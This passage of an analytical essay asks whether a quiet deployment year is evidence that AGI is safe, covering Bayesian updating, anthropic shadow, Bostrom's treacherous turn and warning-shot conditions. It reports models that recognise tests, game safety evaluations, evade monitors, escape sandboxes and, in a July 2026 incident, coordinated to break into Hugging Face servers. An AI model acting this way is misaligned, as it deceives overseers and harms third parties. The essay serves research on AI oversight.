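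How far the estimate falls depends mainly on the chance that a dangerous system would have caused an incident during the year. In the table, the prior probability that the system is dangerous stays at 20%, and the chance that a safe system causes an incident stays at 10%.

| Chance of a visible incident if the system is dangerous | Estimate after a quiet year | Estimate after an incident |
|---|---|---|
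| 15% | 19.1% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 12.2% | 55.6% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 69.2% |

Two people with the same prior can disagree about whether a year without disaster is reassuring, because they may disagree about how soon a dangerous AGI would cause visible trouble. Someone who thinks it would do so almost at once should become much less worried, while someone who thinks it would usually take years should hardly change their mind.

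### Why the forecaster cannot expect reassurance

Before the year begins, the forecaster thinks a quiet year has an 82% chance and an incident 18%. Her average future estimate is

0.82 × 12.2% + 0.18 × 55.6% = 20%

which is exactly where she started. The result does not depend on her numbers. Among the 1,000 imagined systems, 100 of the dangerous ones end up in the quiet group and 100 in the incident group. Sorting them into groups cannot change the total of 200.

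In general, if a person's beliefs are consistent, her current estimate of the risk equals the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she were sure that a year of experience would lower her estimate to 12%, she would already have reason to hold that estimate. She can think that her estimate will probably fall a little and has a smaller chance of rising a lot, as long as the expected change is zero.

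The rule covers only her forecast of her own beliefs. A sceptic who puts the danger at 5% but otherwise agrees with her thinks an incident has only a 12% chance. He should therefore expect her estimate to fall, on average from 20% to 17.4%, while she should expect his to rise, on average from 5% to 6.1%. Each can consistently expect the evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. A prediction that deployment will calm or alarm the public may therefore partly reflect the forecaster's own opinion about whether AGI is dangerous.

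The rule also applies only to estimated probabilities. People can, without being inconsistent, expect their attention to AI and their general unease about it to rise or fall. For example, someone can be sure that AI will matter more to them once their office uses it.

### When the assumptions fail

Both calculations are simpler than a real deployment. The rule of three assumes that tasks are independent, but copies of one model share the same flaws and many users make similar requests. If the 10 million clean tasks came in batches of 1,000 near-identical ones that would all have succeeded or failed together, they count as only 10,000 independent trials. The bound then rises to 3 in 10,000, which at a billion tasks a day allows an average of up to 300,000 failures a day, and those failures would come in clusters.

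Different programs can share weaknesses too. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same software so that one version could compensate for another's errors. This improved reliability much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, an AI that checks another AI's work may miss the same difficult cases.

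A clean record is also weaker evidence if people miss some failures. If they notice only one in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate after 10 million tasks with no observed failures rises from 3 in 10 million to 3 in a million. For internal deployment, outsiders might notice almost none of the failures, so a clean record would give them almost no evidence about the risk.

Conditions can also change, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. A year in which an AGI handles accounts and customer letters without disaster provides little evidence about how safely it would run a power grid. Updates cause a further problem because a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. Butler and Finelli add that if the failure rate varies with time,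 engineers have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more testing.

People may instead judge a new model by the record of the developer's earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen n successes in n attempts should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten models without a disaster, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next model causes one. This risk estimate is probably too low, because the formula treats every attempt as equally hard, whereas developers build each new model to do things the last one could not.

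Use will probably grow, which makes another year without disaster less likely. After one clean year, the observer with no prior opinion puts the chance of a second at one in two if use stays the same, one in three if it doubles, and one in eleven if it grows tenfold. But a clean year at the higher level of use would be stronger evidence of safety than the first year was.

Later quiet years may be weaker evidence of safety than the first. If a dangerous system has an independent 50% chance of causing an incident each year, the forecaster's estimate falls from 12.2% to 7.2% after a second quiet year and to 4.1% after a third. If instead half of all dangerous systems always cause an incident in their first year and the other half look exactly like safe ones, a quiet first year lowers her estimate to 11.1%, and later quiet years don't lower it any further. Models that behave well for strategic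 reasons would belong to the half that looks safe.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three treats all clean records of the same length alike, even if one system came much closer to failing than another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by Anthropic researchers, describes a method that takes into account how close a system came to failing. The method is meant to predict failures among tens of thousands of queries from a test with a few hundred.

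A language model can answer the same query differently each time. If someone asks one question 1,000 times and gets a dangerous answer three times, the query has an "elicitation probability" of 0.3%. A tester who asked it only once would almost certainly record a pass. The method measures this probability for every query in the test and takes the ten highest values. After a mathematical transformation, the highest values tend to lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability in a much larger deployment. For example, testers can use the values for the worst 1 in 100 and the worst 1 in 1,000 queries to predict the value for the worst 1 in 100,000.

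Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimating is the more dangerous error because it gives a developer false confidence.

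They also tested whether models would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy themselves elsewhere. These tests used multiple-choice questions and varied the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. The researchers forecast the highest probability of a bad choice, and were off by 5 percentage points on average. In the harder cases, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the error was 14 points.

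A deployment can be risky even if no single query is. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the total risk could be high even when every query looked fairly safe.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the rule of three gives only an upper bound, not a forecast. The forecasting method's main weakness is that it assumes people will use the model in deployment as they did in the test. Attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a capable system. The experiments also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue beyond that, but checking this would take millions or billions of queries. Multiple-choice answers may also be poor predictors of what an agent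 does during a long task.

Jones and colleagues suggest using the method during deployment too, by tracking how close the model comes to a dangerous answer. If the highest probabilities gradually rose, a developer could become more worried during a year in which nothing went wrong, while the public would see only that nothing had gone wrong.

### Disasters that leave no observers

People can estimate the rate of car crashes by counting them because there are many to count. Estimating the rate of human extinction to within 20% this way would take 96 cases, which nobody could collect. Some philosophers also argue that survivors cannot treat having seen no extinctions as evidence that the risk is low.

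Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) make this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. In their example, an eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption and 5 have an eruption that people survive. Only 5 of the 55 histories with people still alive, or 9.1%, contain an eruption, while the true chance is 5.5 times that. If eruptions always killed everyone, no one would ever find one in their past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history for disasters that would certainly cause extinction.

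The argument also applies outside geology. Physicists have argued that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth with more energy than collider collisions for about 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Ćirković and colleagues reject this defence because nobody would be here to discuss it if the Earth had been destroyed. They say little about AI and note that deep history is generally a poor source of information about man-made dangers. But the same reasoning would apply to a first deployment, because anyone alive a year later would find that AGI had not killed everyone, whatever the risk had been.

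Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that the argument ignores the evidence survival itself provides. Survivors do tend to find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also more probable when disasters are rare, so their survival is evidence of a low rate. The two effects cancel, and the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true rate.

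To show this, Thomas imagines a man who flips a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. His dog may bark each time the coin lands heads, but it stays silent throughout. Silence is more likely if there were few heads, but the man has counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence. Similarly, once geologists have counted the eruptions, knowing that none was fatal doesn't help them estimate how often eruptions occur.

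The man would exist to see the coin flip however it landed, so Thomas adds a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. For her, a long history without fatal eruptions is clearly evidence that they are rare. A geologist on Earth has the same facts about the planet. The only other thing he knows is that he is on Earth, and it is hard to see why that should change his estimate.

Thomas expects one step to remain controversial. Disasters change how many people ever exist, and some theories start from an imagined observer who does not yet know which of those people they are. Under these theories, learning who they are can change the probability the observer assigns to a disaster. Thomas prefers to keep the ordinary rule that beliefs should match known chances and to accept what it implies in strange cases. That seems better, because the alternative would make everyday reasoning about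 risk depend on how many people will live in the future.

If Thomas is right, surviving a year with AGI is evidence that it is safe. Suppose a dangerous system has a 50% chance of killing everyone in its first year and a safe one has no chance of doing so. With the same 20% prior that a system is dangerous, out of 1,000 systems, 100 would cause extinction in the first year, 100 would be dangerous but not yet have done so, and 800 would be safe. Survivors should therefore lower their estimate that their system is dangerous from 20% to 100 out of 900, or 11.1%.

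The average over all outcomes is still 20%, but the rise that balances this fall occurs in the 100 cases where nobody survives. Everyone alive to answer a survey therefore has good reason to be less concerned about this kind of risk than before. If nothing about the system changed, however, the survivors would still face a 5.6% chance of extinction in the second year, compared with 10% in the first.

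## Why good behaviour after release may say little about safety

A year without visible trouble is reassuring only if a dangerous system would probably have caused some by then. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a dangerous AI might behave well while it was weak. Years of good results could then make people less worried even as the danger grew.

### The story of the discredited sceptics

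Bostrom's story begins with AI spreading into vehicles, factories and armies. There are occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck that crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone that fires at civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, so engineers build smarter systems, which crash less often and hit fewer bystanders. People conclude from this data, rather than from philosophy, that AI gets safer as it gets smarter.

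Some researchers then come close to building a general intelligence. They test it in a sandbox, and it behaves better as it gets smarter. Anyone who still warns of catastrophe is in a weak position, because earlier alarmists were repeatedly wrong, the trend contradicts the warnings, whole industries and careers depend on the technology, and the latest tests went as well as they could. The researchers release the AI, and it begins to pursue its own goals at everyone else's expense. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

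The argument has four steps:

1. A misaligned AI gains by behaving well while people can still stop it.
2. Safety records therefore improve as systems get smarter.
3. People conclude that smarter systems are safer.
4. Concern falls just before the danger peaks.

The trucks and drones in the story had accidents because they were incompetent, and more intelligence fixed that. The final system is dangerous because it competently pursues the wrong goal, and more intelligence makes that worse. The public's lesson that smarter AI is safer was therefore true of the earlier systems but doesn't hold for the final one, which is also the only one that has to deceive anyone.

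An AI that behaves well and later turns on people need not have planned to do so from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, and it gets better at it every year. Eventually it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then, it has no bad intention to detect. In another variant, the AI deliberately malfunctions in a way that misleads its engineers, who shut it down but put more trust in a successor with similar goals.

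### What the numbers do when a dangerous system hides

Take the earlier forecaster, who gives a new system a 20% chance of being dangerous and a harmless one a 10% chance of a visible incident in its first year. Her estimates change as follows if dangerous systems hide to different degrees:

| Chance of a visible incident if the system is dangerous | Estimate after a quiet year | Estimate after an incident |
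|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 5% | 20.9% | 11.1% |
| 0% | 21.7% | 0% |

If dangerous and harmless systems are equally likely to cause an incident, an observer learns nothing about whether a system is dangerous from a year with or without one. If dangerous systems are more careful than harmless ones, a year without an incident makes her slightly more worried. Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and 190 of those and 720 of the 800 harmless ones go a year without an incident. Dangerous systems then make up 190 of the 910 incident-free systems, or 20.9%, up from 20% at the start. An incident would reassure her, because a careful, deceptive system would be more likely to have avoided it.

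Her estimate rises only slightly, to 21.7%, even if a dangerous system hides perfectly, so Bostrom's argument mainly removes a reason for reassurance. A clean record becomes suspicious only where harmless systems often go wrong. If half of harmless systems caused an incident in their first year and only 5% of dangerous ones did, a first year without one would raise her estimate to 32.2%.

She may not know which kind of dangerous system she faces. Suppose half of dangerous systems are clumsy and have a 50% chance of a visible incident, while the other half hide and have a 5% chance. After a quiet year, her estimate of the chance that the system is dangerous falls from 20% to 16.8%, but her estimate of the chance that it is dangerous and hiding rises from 10% to 11%. She is right to be less worried overall, but most of the remaining danger is of a kind that another quiet year would not reveal.

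### Would a misaligned AI wait?

*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, gives two reasons a weak AI might cooperate. The AI can get more through trade than by force, and its operators are less likely to switch it off or change its goals if it seems friendly. Both reasons no longer apply once the AI can take what it wants and resist its operators.

This concern applies only if an AI has goals beyond its present task, and training may not produce such goals. Companies mostly train models to finish the job in front of them, and a model whose only goal was that job would gain nothing from being trusted next year. This fits Barak's observation that today's models break rules to complete a task but do not fake the task to serve some other aim. However, tasks are getting longer, and an agent running a year-long project has a reason to keep its operators content for a year, which is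 as long as the record the forecaster relied on. The sponsor example also doesn't require a long-term plan. The objection seems right about present models but less reliable as a forecast.

If ability grows gradually, there should also be models that try something drastic but are too weak to succeed. Current models do misbehave in ways people notice. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave a model a hacking test that a set-up mistake had made impossible. According to AISI, the model tried to cheat by reaching the institute's own systems from outside and set off a security alert. In another AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

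When early models are caught misbehaving, developers train the behaviour away, but they may not be able to tell whether they have removed the motive or only made the model better at hiding it. Recognising that an attempt to seize power would fail is also easier than succeeding at one, so a model could learn to hide its motives long before it was capable enough to act on them successfully. Early failures make it less likely that a model will turn against its developers without any warning, but developers may have already corrected the models that gave those warnings by the time models can do serious harm.

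Bostrom's story has a single leading AI, whereas companies now run many models of different strengths at once. For no misbehaviour to be seen, every misaligned model would have to hold off, and one that acted early could expose the rest. Models can also expose one another, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is now typical to have one advanced AI agent check another's actions and reasoning.

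How much this helps depends on how different the models are. Developers use similar data and copy methods that work, so their models may have the same flaws and gain the same skills at about the same time. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models in a few months. People might also blame a weak model's misbehaviour on its weakness, which is the lesson they drew from the trucks.

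Inspecting a model's internals is the most promising way to address this problem, because it does not rely on the model's behaviour. Researchers can already find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular ideas, including the idea that a situation is fake, and can strengthen or suppress them. If they could find a plan to deceive in the same way, they would not have to rely so heavily on a record of good behaviour to judge whether a model is safe.

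They would still have to show that the method works on a model that is really hiding something. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that validating such a measure takes data from real deployment, which nobody has until the model is deployed. Inspection would also find nothing in a system that, like the sponsor's assistant, has not yet thought of the harmful option. For now, inspection can reveal some bad intentions but cannot rule them out.

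### Have records improved with ability?

The record so far is less smooth than in Bostrom's story. Mythos 5 was more capable than Anthropic's earlier models, yet both Anthropic and AISI found it the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, explains that after incidents during hacking tests, the company raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

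Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is more capable again and did much better. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it was less likely to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it used files or login details from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These results fit the idea that smarter models are safer, although the summer's results did not.

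Developers count past good behaviour as evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment, partly because of its experience with earlier models. The limitations it lists include the possibility that a model's inclinations change suddenly with scale, and that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic is therefore making the inference Bostrom warned about, but as one of several arguments, and it acknowledges his objection. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the newest model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk is still low.

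### How often models recognise a test

The drop from 39% to 3.1% may have happened because Anthropic trained the model to respect limits, or because the model became better at noticing when someone is testing it. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about which explained the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test, and measured rates of it have risen quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models that developers had trained by rewarding successful attempts. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators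 were reading it.

Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic counts something narrower than AISI does, so its figure is consistent with AISI's 96%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains that an investigator reviews each transcript with tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A transcript counts only if it scores at least 6, which requires the readings to connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. AISI would count a transcript in which the model briefly wondered whether it was being tested and carried on as usual, but Anthropic would not.

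By that definition, awareness affected what Mythos 5.2 did in more than two fifths of Anthropic's audits. cheema complains that the system card gives almost no indication of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The audits would still be a fair guide if it had made the model slightly more polite, but nearly worthless if it had made the model hold back from serious misconduct.

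Researchers at OpenAI similarly write that models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable, and that recognising a test has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

### Does recognising a test change what models do?

Experiments differ on whether models behave better when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempts them to cheat and, in some runs, added a line telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

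On a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next best model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. But when peralice tried an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them, and it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. These results came from a couple of days' work and peralice calls them very tentative, but they suggest that much of the improvement came from Fable 5.2 being better at spotting traps.

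An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as Hobbhahn recounts.

By contrast, a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found that all six models it examined handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose moved the score in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

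A model that faked good behaviour in tests would behave worse after release, so good behaviour after release counts against this simplest kind of deception. It is weaker evidence against a treacherous turn, in which an AI waits to misbehave until it is strong enough to succeed. Such an AI would behave well in ordinary use too, because people could still catch it there.

None of these findings establishes intent. Mythos 5.2 was in a test when it wondered whether it was in one, and a careful system ought to notice that. A drop in cheating doesn't require a plan either. Drivers who have learned where the speed cameras are may slow down there out of habit, but the camera records will still make them look more careful than they are. Anyone estimating how a model behaves when nobody is checking should therefore discount its test results, whether or not it has a plan. The motive still matters for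 predicting what the model will do later, because a plan might grow into an attempt to take control and a habit would not.

Misbehaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour, which should not count as important evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in which Mythos 5 attacked real people. The model often reasoned, for reasons that did not hold up, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

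More realistic tests can narrow the gap between testing and deployment but probably cannot close it. As *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues, a test of an untrusted AI has to be safe, while a useful deployment has to give the AI some power to do harm. An AI that had a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe could infer from that alone that it was not in a test. It would need to recognise only a few such opportunities, even if it could not reliably tell tests from deployment. An AI could also look for signs that it had already been in use for a long time, which no test before release can supply.

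### Whether monitors would notice

Once people are using a system, monitoring has to replace the tests done before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

Good behaviour after release may be weak evidence of safety partly because models need to write down less of their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models in AISI's tests was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures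 on how often models leave content out in real use.

AISI also told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An unidentified newer model, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32%. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of runs in the weakest one. The testers had also switched off its safeguards.

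These results measure what a model can do on request, and the many refusals are, if anything, mildly reassuring about what it is inclined to do. Even so, the results make a year without alarms weaker evidence of safety, whether or not any current system is inclined to avoid triggering them.

Monitoring is still useful. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI thinks monitoring still works where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own activity logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, but they were open about this in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully falsified that reasoning. But AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both report that their newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones,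 and OpenAI's agents write noticeably less reasoning if they learn that a monitor is watching.

### Different work under less supervision

A good early record can also mislead even when no AI has deceived anyone. People give a system that has done well more power, longer tasks and less supervision, so its later work differs from the work it was judged on.

Suppose a firm's AI agent prepares 5,000 payments a year and gets one in 1,000 badly wrong. A bookkeeper checks them all and catches 95% of the mistakes, so a bad payment goes out about once every four years. There is a 78% chance that none goes out in the first year. If none does, the firm may conclude that the agent is reliable and stop the checks. About five bad payments a year would then go out, even though the agent is no worse than before. The firm would have stopped the checks because of a good record that was largely due to them.

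Longer tasks also make a serious mistake more likely. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious mistake that nobody corrects, a task of ten steps goes wrong about 1% of the time and a task of 1,000 steps about 63% of the time. Each mistake can also do more harm when the system has more power. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) makes this point about agents in infrastructure and finance, where they have wider access and the stakes are higher. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, says AI systems are already moving towards longer and more autonomous work.

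Developers can make tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that removes users' identities from recent deployment conversations and replays them with a new model. This addresses both evaluation awareness and unrealistic test questions. But the conversations come from users of an older model, so they cannot include tasks that people will hand over only to a better one.

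Extending a system's responsibilities in small steps protects well against this kind of failure. The firm could first stop checking only payments under £100, notice the errors and bring the bookkeeper back before it lost much money. Small steps would help less against an AI that was waiting, because it would have a reason to handle every small payment correctly until the firm trusted it with the large ones.

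## When an AI failure works as a warning

A visible failure can be strong evidence about a system that may be hiding its aims, while a year without incidents is weak evidence. A single incident raised the earlier forecaster's estimate from 20% to 55.6%. Real people have to hear of the failure, agree that AI caused it and connect it to a larger danger before they react as she did. A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that leads people to take a larger danger seriously. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether one will happen and what effect it would have.

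### Whether an alarm is possible

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI. A fire alarm is poor evidence of fire, worse than smoke under a door, but it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. A student alone in a room with signs of a fire acts on them 75% of the time. People in a group hold back out of fear of embarrassment rather than doubt about the fire. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes him as saying that without an alarm for AGI, people can either act anyway or wait until, at best, it is too late to help much.

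His argument allows evidence to pile up and individuals to change their minds. It denies only that any of this would make alarm respectable.

By late 2023, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, Britain had hosted a summit on AI safety, and leading scientists had signed a statement that mentioned extinction, even though AI's economic effects were still tiny. One critic of Yudkowsky concluded that many stories of AI catastrophe wrongly assume people won't pay attention. The critic expected governments to tighten their rules as AI spread, as they had for earlier technologies, and estimated a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the United States would require sensible checks for deception in the most powerful models. This is a reason for campaigners to worry more about the quality of the rules than about whether governments adopt any.

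Others in the field doubted that the trend would continue by itself. They argued that campaigners had produced much of the attention, which could fade or reverse without them. The summit's declaration was vague and barely mentioned control. Sensible rules for companies might also leave open models, which anyone can download, largely unregulated.

Events since then support both sides. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive. The critic was also forecasting rules rather than public opinion, and pointed out that rules could be strict even if few Americans ranked AI as the most important issue.

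One author argued in 2026 that the world does not need a disaster to take AI risk seriously. The author had watched concern grow for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026. In this view, most people care but have not been paying attention, so job losses, an open letter or a nearly harmless incident could be enough. The author adds that politicians have a personal reason to act early, because a single AI failure could kill them along with everyone else, and compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had set one off.

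The comparison with nuclear weapons is less encouraging than it looks, because leaders can take a danger seriously and still make it worse. Governments that understood the bomb hurried to build it, and the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete disarmament but never agreed on how to do it. One reader of the argument raised a different objection, that most people's beliefs change when something affects them emotionally, though a vivid fictional scenario might do this as well as a real event.

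An American campaigner for a pause in AI development thinks colleagues who hope for warning shots misunderstand how they work. An event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. Suppose an AI that controls life support kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while lawyers offer explanations that suit their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have accepted a different explanation or stopped following the news.

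ChatGPT was the warning for this campaigner, who changed careers within months. Millions of other people used the same chatbot to write emails without taking it as a warning, but the campaigner had thought about linguistics for years and found the implications of a fluent machine obvious.

Preparation matters, but shocks can still open opportunities that patient persuasion does not. Readers of the campaigner's argument mentioned political science research on "focusing events", sudden shocks that briefly get policymakers' attention. Someone who expects such events will keep proposals ready, which is different from hoping for a disaster.

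### Eight conditions for a warning

Researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development set out in 2026 what an event must do to bring about effective action. It should be:

- Likely: plausible given what people know now.
- Timely: early enough for people to prevent the larger disaster.
- Visceral: something people feel as well as read about.
- Sudden: a recognisable moment, because people get used to gradual change.
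- Unexpected: far enough outside what people thought possible to make them reconsider.
- Attributed to AI: people have to blame AI, whether or not it was actually at fault.
- Productive of backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development, not keen on more of it.
- Met by an available response: someone well placed already has a workable policy to offer.

The researchers leave out the last condition when they judge particular cases because it depends more on earlier policy work than on the event. If the conditions were independent, an event with an 80% chance of meeting each one would have only a 17% chance of meeting all eight. They are not independent, and an event might work as a warning without meeting every one, but even a terrible disaster can easily fail to work as a warning.

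A pandemic that someone created with AI's help might not work as a warning, even though it would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and proving that AI had helped design a virus would be even harder. The company whose model was used might have no record of the conversation, or might prefer to hide it. A backlash against AI is also doubtful, because doctors would use AI to fight the outbreak and governments would focus on preparing for the next pandemic. A severe pandemic could even overwhelm governments while AI development continued, leaving them too little time to prevent further AI disasters.

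Military uses of AI are not much better as warnings. Armies adopt AI gradually and partly in secret. About 80,000 American personnel already use the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and speeds up targeting. Footage of an armed robot confronting a person would be disturbing, but viewers might blame the manufacturer or the police force that deployed it rather than AI in general. Ukraine's general staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30%, so the public could reasonably want more of them. If software let one drone defeat ten, defence officials would notice, but they would probably respond by buying the software.

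Cyberattacks on infrastructure are easier to feel and to trace. A 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which did not involve AI, caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States. A more sophisticated attack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 left about 230,000 people without electricity for a few hours but drew little attention outside the security field. The researchers therefore think that disruption of daily life matters more than technical skill. But they doubt that another attack would surprise anyone, and they expect its victims to ask for better AI defences.

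They conclude that there may never be a warning that leads to an adequate response. That conclusion depends on a high standard of adequacy, which they set because they believe superintelligence built with present understanding would kill everyone. An incident could make millions of people more worried and still fail their test if governments did nothing. Raising concern is easier than halting development, so their conditions are more useful for predicting policy than opinion.

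### The break-in at Hugging Face

The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 is the best test so far of these ideas. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could turn security flaws into working attacks, and had reduced their safeguards to find the upper limit of their ability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible. Agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

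*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, in which Cotra took part. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and 700 had worked together on the attack. They left more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in less than a week. The agents had already worked out how to get the answers to their tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn more about the automatic scorer, which they thought would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack did not help them.

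Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. A team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these earlier signs were.

Other companies had similar incidents. Anthropic had reported cases in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that by late September several other developers had disclosed that their models had gone rogue and even hacked websites.

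### Misconduct, poor containment or publicity

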